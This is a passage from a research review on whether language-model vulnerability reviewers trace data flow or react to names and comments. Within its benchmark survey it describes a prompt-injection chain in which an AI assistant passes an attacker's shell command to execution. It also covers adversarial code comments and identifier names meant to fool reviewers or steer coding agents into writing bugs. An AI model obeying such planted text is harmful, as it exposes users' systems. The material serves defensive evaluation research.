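    if (strict && i >= TABLE_LEN)
        i = TABLE_LEN - 1;
    return i;
}
```

Despite its name, the function keeps `i` inside the table only if `strict` is not zero. In *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues use a similar function to explain why they built BugLens, which applies a language model to the output of a taint analyser called Suture. Only 24 of the 251 alerts that Suture raised on the kernel's device drivers were real, a precision of 0.10.

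Suture does the taint tracking, and BugLens then uses the model in two stages. The first tests whether the tainted value could cause any harm if an attacker could set it to anything and no check worked. This eliminates alerts about operations that are harmless anyway, such as a timer calculation that is meant to overflow. On 120 alerts from the kernel's sound drivers, OpenAI's o3-mini removed 60 of the 98 false ones at this stage and kept all 22 real bugs.

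In the second stage, the model has to take the checks seriously:

1. It works out the conditions under which the program gets to the dangerous operation.
2. It follows the tainted value backwards and collects every check on the way.
3. For each check, it works out when the check applies and what range of values it lets through.
4. It decides whether any value that gets through could still do harm.

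The model can request the definitions of functions and variables as it goes. BugLens left 33 of Suture's alerts standing, including all 24 real ones, which raised precision to 0.72. Four of those 24 were bugs that people had dismissed as false alarms in the original Suture study. (A bug that both the people and BugLens had dismissed would not appear in these figures, so the perfect recall is relative to the known bugs.)

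Li and colleagues compared the full procedure with a plain question about whether the reported case was vulnerable. These are the errors on the 120 sound-driver alerts:

| Model | Plain question: bugs missed | Plain question: false alarms | Full procedure: bugs missed | Full procedure: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| o1 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 23 | 1 | 9 |
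| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 42 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 51 | 13 | 2 |

When asked the plain question, o3-mini missed 18 of the 22 bugs. Li and colleagues attribute this to surface features. They argue that the model labels code safe because it contains a check, without working out whether the check applies. This is another version of the shortcut argument, with a cue that suggests safety instead of danger. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on reading the model's mistakes. Li and colleagues did not add or remove ineffective checks to measure how much the presence of a check affects the model's answer.

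Dividing the job into two stages explains only part of the improvement. With both stages but without the detailed instructions and worked examples for analysing checks, o3-mini still missed ten bugs. Adding these reduced that number to zero. So o3-mini could reason about conditions and ranges, but often didn't unless the prompt told it how. The data-flow view is therefore right about what this model could do, though the surface-feature view may well be right about what it did by default.

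With the procedure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised far fewer false alarms but missed more of the real bugs, over half of them. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may need less guidance.

### Checking code against a written requirement

The highest score on vulnerable functions and their fixes calls for more caution. Wang and Huang's system, Phoenix, flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the fixed one in 64.4% of PrimeVul pairs. It uses three models in sequence. The first cuts both versions down to the relevant lines. The second writes a *behavioural contract*, a short statement of what secure code must do, in a format called Gherkin ("given" a situation, "when" something happens, "then" the program must respond in a certain way). The third judges each version against the contract.

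The first two models are given the vulnerable version, the fixed version, the public description of the vulnerability and the developer's note on the fix. In practice, a reviewer has only the code. Wang and Huang compare their result with 21.4% for RASM-Vul, a system that looks up similar past vulnerabilities. But the third model is given a contract that states the difference between the two versions, which makes its task far easier than finding the vulnerability.

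Phoenix shows that models of 7 to 14 billion parameters can often check a specific requirement once it has been stated, but the system still failed on more than a third of the pairs. It is also unclear how much data flow the third model has to follow. The second model's prompt calls for the exact boundary condition or null check, so a contract for the earlier buffer example might require the function to reject text longer than 23 characters. The third model could then look for a line that compares the length with the buffer size, without tracing where the text came from.

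Some of Phoenix's apparent false positives may be correct. Wang and Huang examined 97 fixed functions that it had flagged and found genuine security concerns in 17 of them.

*VulAgent* (2025) describes a system that forms its own hypothesis about a vulnerability, including the conditions that trigger it and the path the program would take, and then tests the hypothesis against the surrounding code. It judged 246% more pairs correctly on average than earlier systems and reduced the false positive rate by about 36%. Relative gains this large are easier to achieve from a low starting point (246% more than 10% is about 35%). The results still support the data-flow view, because the system states a path and then tests it, which is roughly what following data flow means.

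### Agents that find their own route

In ZeroFalse and BugLens, a conventional tool has already connected the source to the sink, but coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code have to make that connection themselves. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* tested both agents on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, with Codex running GPT-5.4 and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two agents averaged 60% recall on the C and C++ vulnerabilities. On the Java ones, Codex found 64% and Claude Code 82%. CodeQL found about 14% in each group, so relying on an analyser of that kind can't explain the agents' success.

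The agents rely heavily on names when they search for relevant code. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents ran text searches but missed a memory leak because neither noticed that a function called `nlmsg_new` allocates memory. The researchers then gave the agents a list of each project's own functions for allocating and releasing memory. Codex's recall on 50 memory leaks rose from 68% to 90%, and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. Many of the misses therefore happened because the agents did not recognise a name and never examined the right code. They usually reached the correct verdict once they knew where to look.

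They could still lose track of the program's path. In ImageMagick, an image-processing program, Claude Code decided that a block of memory was safe because a later line releases it. But the function can return before reaching that line, and then the memory leaks.

The study's figures on false alarms are the strongest evidence against the data-flow view, at least at first sight. Of 5,896 false alarms, 63% arose because a tool misclassified a point in the program, for example by treating a harmless function as a source or sink. Another 15% arose because the tool lost the context when data crossed between functions or files. (Codex assigned these causes, and a manual check of 425 cases found 88% of them correct.)

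But these totals combine very different tools:

| Tool | All false alarms | Misclassified points | Lost context across functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 1,870 | 1,640 | 96 |
| Four conventional analysers | 1,888 | 726 | 531 |
| Claude Code | 103 | 43 | 20 |
| Codex | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Other systems built on language models | 2,026 | 1,322 | 214 |

Most of the lost-context errors came from analysers that contain no language model. In IRIS, which accounts for 44% of the misclassified points, the language model labels the sources and sinks, and CodeQL then traces the data between them. If the model labels a harmless function as a sink, CodeQL can trace the data correctly and still produce a false alarm. This is a serious weakness, but it comes from misunderstanding what a function does rather than from failing to follow data.

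Wording may cause some of these misclassifications, though one case can't show how common this is. A detector mistook a variable named `new` for newly allocated memory and warned that it might be empty. In C++, `new` is the keyword that allocates memory.

On 24 current projects, 9 of Codex's 44 warnings were false, compared with 103 of Claude Code's 131. Codex made about 32 tool calls per warning and Claude Code about 21, which fits the researchers' explanation that Claude Code often reported a suspicious location before confirming the data's route. Codex also first judged which warnings were real, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of those judgements on warnings from all the tools and agreed with 94%.

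Older agents did much worse on pairs. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues built JitVul from 879 vulnerable functions and their fixes (*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, 2025). They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tools to list a function's callers, list the functions it calls, and retrieve any function's code. With the tools, the models judged both versions correctly in 12.6–20.2% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 1.0–17.6% without them. The agents still flagged both versions in about 35–50% of pairs.

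The comparison slightly overstates the tools' benefit. GPT-4o improved from 1.0% to 17.6% when it received the tools and a bare prompt. But it also reached 17.6% without tools when the prompt included worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, and adding the tools to that prompt added only about one point. Guessing at random would get 25% of pairs right, so none of these results is good evidence of data-flow tracking. Yildiz and colleagues also observed that the models often "over-analyze" the fixed version, speculating about problems with the check that had removed the vulnerability. Both models date from 2024, and the project-scale results suggest that agents have improved a great deal since, although that study did not test them on fixed versions.

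### Asking a model whether data gets through

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports another apparently damaging result. The paper studies programs that call a language model partway through. An attacker could send OpenClaw, an AI assistant, a message containing a shell command that prints the machine's password file. OpenClaw put the message into a prompt, the model sometimes returned the command as an instruction to run, and OpenClaw ran it. The attack works only if the attacker's text is preserved in the model's answer and the program passes that answer to a dangerous operation.

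The researchers collected 353 pairs of an inserted text and a sink from 62 Python files. In 110 of them, an attacker who controlled the text could affect the sink. They showed GPT-5.5 the program, the prompt, the model's output and the sink, and asked whether the attacker's text could reach the sink. GPT-5.5 found 39% of the real flows, and 69% of the flows it reported were real. Three other models found between 45% and 68% of the real flows.

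PRISM, the researchers' own method, separates the two parts of the question. It first labels what the called model did with the inserted text (copied it, summarised it, ignored it and so on) and rules out cases where the text did not influence the output. For the remaining cases, it gives GPT-5.5 only the source code and the sink, and has it judge whether the called model's answer reaches the sink. Recall rose from 39% to 94%, and precision from 69% to 73%.

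The labels can rule out flows that GPT-5.5 reported but can't add ones it missed, so the whole gain in recall must come from asking a narrower question about the code. GPT-5.5 also didn't say yes to everything, since that would have given a precision of little more than 31%. The low score on the direct question is therefore weak evidence about ordinary code review. GPT-5.5 could trace data through the code quite well, but it did badly when it also had to judge what another language model would do with the text. Most of the flows that PRISM still missed ran through callbacks, framework code or processes with several steps, where the route is hard to see from the program text.

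### Vulnerabilities that nobody had reported

Defenders of the data-flow view can also cite the vulnerabilities that frontier models now find in real software. *AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) describes a 27-year-old bug that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD, and 18 real vulnerabilities found by the systems in AIxCC, a competition run by the US research agency DARPA. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that testers using Mythos found vulnerabilities in secret US government systems. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

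Memorised labels can't explain these finds, because nobody had published the vulnerabilities. A dangerous word also isn't enough to identify a bug that has survived for 27 years. The same word will usually appear in many harmless places, so somebody or something had to work out why this one was different.

The model may not have done that work by reading the code, though. An agent can pick suspicious places by their wording, write an attack for each one, run the program and report only the attacks that succeed. Every vulnerability it reports will be real, even if most of its first guesses were wrong. To learn how the model judges code, we would need its initial verdicts, including the ones it later abandoned, and a count of the similar places it passed over, neither of which appears in a list of confirmed vulnerabilities.

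Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns logic bugs, which are harder to confirm automatically in this way. A logic bug violates an unstated rule about how the software should behave, and it rarely causes a crash or any other failure that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models on known and previously unknown logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. This suggests that the models themselves supply much of the understanding. But a logic bug may involve no tainted data flowing to a sink, as with a missing permission check, so success here is only indirect evidence of data-flow tracking.

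Finding the right place and judging it correctly are also separate skills. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, collects nine bugs that Mythos found and tests whether other models can find them unaided. Several models could identify all nine when someone pointed them to the code and told them what to look for. But the author had kept only bugs that Claude Opus could explain when shown them, so we can't infer from this result how often models manage this in general. The result does fit the memory-leak experiment, in which the agents judged code well once they had a good idea of where to look.

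### How much of the tracking the model does

The systems divide the work as follows:

| System | Chooses the source and sink | Connects them | Left to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroFalse | CodeQL | CodeQL | Is the reported route real? |
| BugLens | Suture | Suture | Could the value do harm, and do the checks stop it? |
| IRIS | Language model | CodeQL | Which functions are sources and sinks, and is the reported route real? |
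| PRISM's question about code | Researchers | Language model | Does the data get to the sink? |
| Codex and Claude Code | Language model | Language model | The whole analysis |

In ZeroFalse and BugLens, the tool does nearly all the long-distance tracking. The model works out what a list contains, when a check applies and which values get past it. This is still data-flow reasoning, and conventional analysers do it badly, as their false alarms show. But the scores of 0.955 and 0.72 are for the tool and model combined, and neither model would have reached them if simply asked about the same alerts.

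PRISM's question about code and the results from project-scale agents are better evidence of what a model can do alone. GPT-5.5 recovered 94% of the flows when it was given the source code and both ends of each flow. The agents had to find both ends themselves in whole repositories, and they recovered roughly 60–80% of the known vulnerabilities. Current models can therefore do much of the tracking without an analyser, and they need outside help mainly to choose where to start and to follow long or indirect routes. The agents also relied on names most visibly when choosing where to start.

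## Does the verdict change when only the wording changes?

A reviewer that follows data flow should give the same verdict after an edit that doesn't change a program's behaviour. Renaming a variable or adding a comment doesn't change the data flow, so if the verdict changes after such an edit, it must have depended at least partly on the text.

An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret. The reviewer may have traced the data, but the edit may also have left in place the words the reviewer reacts to. Or the reviewer may flag nearly every program, in which case an edit can't make it flag many more.

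### Six edits aimed at particular words

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, ran an early test of this kind on eight chat models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Google's PaLM 2 and three sizes of Meta's CodeLlama. Their benchmark, SecLLMHolmes, starts from 48 short hand-written programs in C and Python. These cover eight common weaknesses, with three vulnerable programs and three patched ones for each. The team edited some of them in six ways that might mislead a reviewer who judges by words:

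| Edit | Programs | Likely effect on a reviewer that judges by words |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables to `buffer`, then ask about buffer overflows | 12, vulnerable and patched | flags more |
| Rename functions to `vulnerable_func` | 12 patched | flags more |
| Rename functions to `non_vulnerable_func` | 12 vulnerable | clears more |
| Add `strcpy` or `strcat`, used safely | 12, vulnerable and patched | flags more |
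| Add a sanitizing function that doesn't fix the flaw | 9 vulnerable | clears more |
| Hide a dangerous call behind a macro with a safe name | 9 | clears more |

One of the macros, `FGETS(buffer, buffer_len, stdin)`, looks like a call to `fgets`, which respects a size limit, but it discards the limit and calls `gets`. Adding a call to `strcpy` makes the program do something extra, so it doesn't strictly preserve the program's meaning, but it doesn't change whether the program is vulnerable.

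Each model answered three prompts: a plain question, the elaborate prompt with worked examples that had worked best for it, and the best one without examples. The next table shows how many answers were right before the edit and wrong after it, with ranges across the three prompts.

| Model | Safe `strcpy` or `strcat` (of 12) | Useless sanitizer (of 9) | `vulnerable_func` (of 12) | `non_vulnerable_func` (of 12) |
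|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0–2 | 0–5 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 1–3 | 0–3 |
| PaLM 2 (chat-bison) | 0 | 0–4 | 1–5 | 4–8 |
| PaLM 2 (codechat-bison) | 0–1 | 0–6 | 3–5 | 1–9 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 1 | 0–1 | 3–4 | 3–9 |

### Why safe `strcat` cost so few answers

Ullah and colleagues write that all the models flagged safe uses of `strcat` as vulnerable. That is hard to reconcile with their counts, in which at most two of GPT-4's 12 answers went from right to wrong and none of chat-bison's did.

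Part of the reason is that the counts include only answers that went from right to wrong. A model that flags all 12 programs is right about the six vulnerable ones and wrong about the six patched ones. If it flags all 12 again after someone adds a safe `strcat`, none of its answers has gone from right to wrong, even though six of them are still wrong.

This probably explains some of the low numbers. In a separate test that repeated the plain question ten times, CodeLlama-34B and both PaLM 2 models flagged the patched version of one buffer program every time. GPT-4 cleared both the patched and vulnerable versions every time, so it did have correct answers to lose on the patched one. Its small losses are therefore better evidence that a safe `strcat` didn't determine its verdict.

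The same edit did much more damage to GPT-4's explanations, turning between 2 and 7 of the 12 from right to wrong, depending on the prompt. One program in the paper shows how a verdict can stay right while the reason goes wrong. The program replaces special characters with longer codes and allows four bytes for each character, but an ampersand becomes `&amp;`, which takes five, so a string of ampersands overflows the buffer. When the program contained a safely used `strcat`, GPT-4 correctly called it vulnerable but blamed the `strcat`. When the program instead used `strncat`, which has a reputation for being safer, GPT-4 called it safe, although the overflow was still there.

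The name of one call seems to have decided the verdict in that program, but this is a single example that the researchers picked. Their counts of wrong explanations are noisier than their counts of wrong verdicts, because they scored explanations automatically by similarity to a reference. When they checked 100 of these scores by hand, they found seven errors.

Some verdicts will change after any edit at all, so the team also made seven trivial edits, such as random names, extra whitespace and unreachable code. This gives a rough baseline for GPT-4:

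| Prompt | Answers lost to trivial edits (of 84) | Answers lost to the six targeted edits (of 66) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0 | 5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12 | 3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with worked examples | 0 | 10 |

With the plain question and with the worked examples, the targeted edits caused losses that trivial edits did not. Half of the ten losses in the last row came from useless sanitizers. With step-by-step reasoning alone, GPT-4 changed its answer more often after edits to whitespace and random names than after misleading words, so we can conclude little from its three losses to targeted edits there. The comparison is approximate because the trivial edits covered only two of the eight weaknesses.

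The name `non_vulnerable_func` had by far the largest effect on the weaker models. CodeLlama-34B and codechat-bison each lost up to 9 of 12 answers, and CodeLlama-13B, one of the smaller models in the paper's appendix, lost 10. A model that flags everything starts this test with all 12 answers right and can lose every one, so these numbers alone don't show that function names matter more than `strcat`. The name is also an unusual cue because it states a verdict rather than hinting at danger as `strcpy` does. The edit shows that several models from 2023 would change their answers to match an unsupported claim about the code, even when the claim was part of the code they had to judge.

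### Renaming variables, methods and classes

Newer models cope better with ordinary renaming. Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, tried 22 models on the OWASP Benchmark, the same collection of small Java programs that ZeroFalse used. They asked each model to find vulnerabilities in the original programs and again after renaming the variables, methods and classes. These are the results for the ten best models:

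| Model | Precision, original | Recall, original | F1, original | F1, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| o3-mini | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Deepcoder (14B) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
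| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| CodeGemma (7B) | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| CodeLlama (70B) | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Renaming lowers the average score by about 0.02. Roughly half of the benchmark's programs are vulnerable, so a reviewer that flagged every program would score about 0.67, and several models in the lower half of the table score barely above that. They catch nearly every vulnerability but are wrong about almost half of what they flag, as you would expect from a model that flags nearly everything. Such a model is stable under renaming because it gives almost every program the same verdict.

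The results for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini are more informative because these models clearly distinguish vulnerable programs from safe ones, and still do so without the original names. Some of o3-mini's verdicts did change, since its precision rose from 0.82 to 0.84 and its recall fell from 0.90 to 0.88, but the two changes cancelled out in F1.

Fine-tuned detectors mostly tolerate renaming too. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) replaced every variable, parameter and string in their C and C++ test functions with placeholders such as `VAR0` and `STRING0`. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable functions flagged and the share of safe functions cleared, fell by only 1% on average. This was an even smaller drop than the 4 to 7 points in F1 that Huang and colleagues found with TrapEval's rewrites. Without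 the names, the detectors raised fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerabilities, so the names had been making them slightly more likely to flag code.

One exception is *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on extracts that contain only the code along a suspicious data flow. Renaming the parameters to random strings cut the model's recall from 0.95 to 0.70 on SVEN, a dataset it had not seen, even though such training would be expected to make it less sensitive to names than most models. The same edit changed almost nothing on FormAI, a synthetic dataset that was part of its training.

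Before the renaming, the model flagged most of the functions in SVEN. The published scores imply that it flagged about three-quarters of the safe functions before the renaming and about 60% afterwards. The random names made it flag fewer functions, both vulnerable and safe, and narrowed the gap between the two rates. Training on data-flow extracts evidently didn't stop the model from using parameter names, at least on unfamiliar code.

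### Rewriting the structure

Text also includes the order and layout of the code, and here the fine-tuned detectors did worse. Consider these two fragments:

```c
/* original */
if (n < sizeof(buf))
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
else
    reject();

/* condition negated */
if (!(n < sizeof(buf)))
    reject();
else
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
```

Li and colleagues applied rewrites like this one, which don't change what the code does, to their 23,144 test functions. They changed one place at a time and got 48,182 variants. Negating conditions lowered the detectors' balanced accuracy by 15.8% on average, while splitting a compound condition into separate branches lowered it by only 1.3%. The drops from swapping `for` and `while` loops or reversing comparisons (`a < b` into `b > a`) fell in between.

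Removing line breaks lowered the performance of PDBERT, one of the small detectors, by about 6.9%, because it had learned from code that still had them. Masking every name lowered performance by an average of 1%.

The researchers suggest that negating a condition moves related lines further apart, which makes the data flow harder to follow. That may be right, but a detector that looked for familiar arrangements of code without following any data would presumably also do worse after the same rewrite. In either case, dangerous-looking words don't explain these losses, because the two fragments contain the same words.

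UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average across the structural rewrites. This is compatible with Weissberg and colleagues' finding that changes in simple code metrics went along with changes in UniXcoder's predictions, because negating a condition doesn't change the number of variables, pointer dereferences or memory allocations. A detector that relied on those counts could pass the test easily, so UniXcoder's robustness to these rewrites doesn't prove that it follows data flow.

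### Comments that claim the code is safe

Comments don't change what a program does, and anyone who can submit code can write them. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short vulnerable programs in Python, JavaScript and Java and gave each several sets of comments. Comments in the main adversarial set said, for example, that a security team had already approved a database query, cited an invented ticket number and told the reviewer not to report the problem. Eight models reviewed the programs, producing 9,366 evaluations across all types of comment and prompt.

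This table compares programs without comments and the same programs with the adversarial ones:

| Model | Caught, no comments | Caught, adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
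| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

To test for a real effect, Thornton looked only at the programs on which a model's result changed. If the comments had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For DeepSeek Chat there were six changes, one in one direction and five in the other. The chance of a split at least that uneven is

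p = 2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.22

That is the smallest of the eight p-values, so none of the effects is statistically significant. More elaborate deceptions, such as a detailed fake sign-off or a false argument that cited real security standards, worked no better on the 30 programs where Thornton tried them.

The last three models' results changed on 22 to 29 programs out of 100, but about equally in both directions. The comments didn't make these models reliably more lenient, which is what an attacker would want. It is unclear whether the comments caused any of these changes, because each model reviewed each version once, at a setting that allows some randomness. Some results might have changed if the model had reviewed the same text again.

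There are a few reasons not to read too much into the absence of an effect:

- Every program was vulnerable. A model that flags everything would get a perfect score with any comments, and Thornton did not measure false alarms.
- One hundred programs are too few to detect a small effect. Five new misses and no new catches would give p = 0.063.
- A response counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the vulnerability. An adversarial comment may itself contain the words "SQL injection", and a model that repeated them while declaring the code safe would get credit for catching the problem. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out in the comparison, but this one could occur only when the comments were present. In an audit of 74 responses, such echoes were rare.

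Some evidence also suggests that a few of the misses were real. The five commercial models newly missed a total of 14 vulnerabilities with the ordinary prompt, 4 when told to treat all comments as untrusted, and 10 when told to list the sources and sinks and trace the data between them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that telling models to follow the data does not by itself make them ignore everything else.

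Adversarial comments caused three models to miss the flaw in the same Java program, which was in a multi-step authorization process. No other program's comments fooled more than one model. A claim that another part of the system handles security is hard to refute from such a short program, but a reviewer can check a claim that a database query is safe by reading the query. This is only a guess from one example, but it would fit the idea that wording matters most when the code doesn't show whether the program is safe.

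### When the code settles the answer

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, though not on vulnerabilities. They gave models a function and two descriptions and asked which description was right. They then replaced the names in the function either with placeholders such as `var0` or with names from an unrelated function. In the second case, the wrong description was of the unrelated function.

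They also ran a control experiment on type inference, which means working out what kind of value a variable holds. From 217 Python projects, they chose 317 variables whose types were clear from the nearby code. For example, if a program sets `count = []` and then appends items to it, `count` must be a list, even though the name suggests a number. They changed only the name of each chosen variable.

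| Task | Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the description | GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| Infer the type | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 90.5% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

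In the description task, three of the four models did as well, or almost as well, with placeholders as with the original names, so they could evidently understand the functions without the names. Yet misleading names lowered their scores by 20 to 25 points. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a model capable of reading the structure can still follow the words when the two conflict.

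In the type task, replacing the original names never changed accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini was more accurate with misleading names than with placeholders, although misleading names might be expected to reduce accuracy.

Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when the answer is easy to recover from nearby code. That is plausible, but they also changed all the function's own names in the description task and only one in the type task. It would be useful to test type inference when every name is misleading.

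If the same pattern holds for code review, a reviewer should be harder to mislead about a constant that reaches `strcpy` two lines later than about data that passes through several functions. But the models in this experiment are old, and stronger ones may work out more from the code before they rely on names.

Evidence on more recent models is mixed. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that harmless-looking names can make models confidently misread deliberately obscured code, but that models trained to reason are more robust. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed such code. However, Thornton's comments made the same model miss only one extra vulnerability. These two results are compatible, since a model can copy a bad name without being misled by it, and reconstructing code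 is a different task from judging it. Names may influence models that write code more than models that review it. In *NameTrap* (2026), carefully chosen variable names steered coding agents into writing vulnerabilities.

### The dangerous names themselves

Nearly all of these edits leave the most suspicious words unchanged. A researcher can freely rename a program's own variables and functions, but renaming a call to `strcpy` would normally break the program. The C and C++ experiment replaced variables, parameters and strings with placeholders, which left `strcpy` and `memcpy` unchanged, and adversarial comments don't change them either. A detector could therefore pass most of these tests while relying heavily on the names of library calls. The older experiment that inserted blocks of calls typical of safe or vulnerable functions suggests that some small detectors do rely heavily on them.

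There is a partial way around this in Python. Shen and colleagues added a line that gave an outside function a new local name, then used only the new name in the rest of the code, so the original name appeared once but not where the program used the function. In a task where models judged whether a description matched the code, this lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points beyond the effect of placeholders and of inserting a similar block of dead code. So the names of outside functions do seem to affect the result on their own, at least when a model is working out what code is for. The Rust keyword `unsafe` can't be renamed even in this way, because the compiler requires that exact word.

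A search of papers from 2026 found no test that isolates the effect of `eval`, `exec` or `unsafe` on a current model's verdict. Researchers have rerun SecLLMHolmes's vulnerable and patched pairs on newer models, but those pairs measure how a model responds to a fix, not to wording alone. The closest direct test of how a dangerous name affects a general model is still the safe `strcpy` and `strcat` edit from 2023, which used 12 small C programs and counted only the answers that got worse.

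## Does the verdict change when only the security-relevant logic changes?

A reviewer should keep its verdict when someone renames the variables, but it should also change its verdict when an edit removes the vulnerability and leaves nearly all the wording alone. Many security fixes are edits of this kind because they touch only a few lines. For example, a developer adds a length check or widens an integer and leaves the rest of the function unchanged.

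### The four outcomes of a paired test

A *paired test* shows a reviewer a vulnerable function and, separately, its fixed version, and scores the two verdicts together. The earlier code that copies a line from the network into a 24-byte buffer makes a simple pair:

```c
/* vulnerable */
char buf[24];  char *s = read_line(sock);
strcpy(buf, s);

/* fixed */
char buf[24];  char *s = read_line(sock);
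if (strlen(s) < sizeof(buf))
    strcpy(buf, s);
```

There are four possible outcomes:

| Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| flagged | cleared | correct |
| flagged | flagged | both flagged |
| cleared | cleared | both cleared |
| cleared | flagged | reversed |

*Pair-correct* is the share of pairs with the correct outcome. To interpret it, we need to know what a reviewer would score if it couldn't tell the two versions apart. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, compare real models with a null model, an imaginary reviewer that flags every function with the same probability p. It judges each version independently, so the probabilities multiply:

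- both flagged: p × p = p²
- both cleared: (1 − p) × (1 − p) = (1 − p)²
- correct: p × (1 − p)
- reversed: (1 − p) × p

The correct and reversed outcomes are equally likely, so the *net score*, pair-correct minus the share of reversed pairs, is zero for every value of p. The net score also equals the share of vulnerable versions flagged minus the share of fixed versions flagged, because pairs with both versions flagged add equally to both shares. The gaps of 3 to 6 percentage points that Huang and colleagues found for TrapEval's reasoning models are therefore net scores of 0.03 to 0.06.

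F1 behaves quite differently. Half the functions in a paired test are vulnerable, and the null model flags both kinds equally often, so its precision is ½. Its recall is p. This gives

F1 = 2 × ½ × p / (½ + p) = 2p / (1 + 2p)

| p | Both flagged | Both cleared | Correct | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1% | 9% | 9% | 0 | 0.64 |
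| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.67 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the null model's F1 from 0.50 to 0.64, even though its output still doesn't depend on the code and its pair-correct rate falls from 25% to 9%. Real models show the same effect. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.66 when it judged only 1% of JitVul pairs correctly.

### How 68 models judged functions and their fixes

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven commercial models through their APIs on six sets of C and C++ pairs. They drew 200 pairs each from PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul and JitVul, used all 33 from SecLLMHolmes, and took 1,000 from a collection they had pooled. They also ran 61 open models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 pooled pairs. Each model saw one function at a time, without its callers, and gave a verdict with a short justification. They asked three times and took the majority verdict.

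Pair-correct ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 across the 42 combinations of API model and benchmark. These are the results on the 1,000 pooled pairs:

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.095 | 0.590 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.158 | 0.628 |
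| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 0.126 | 0.661 |
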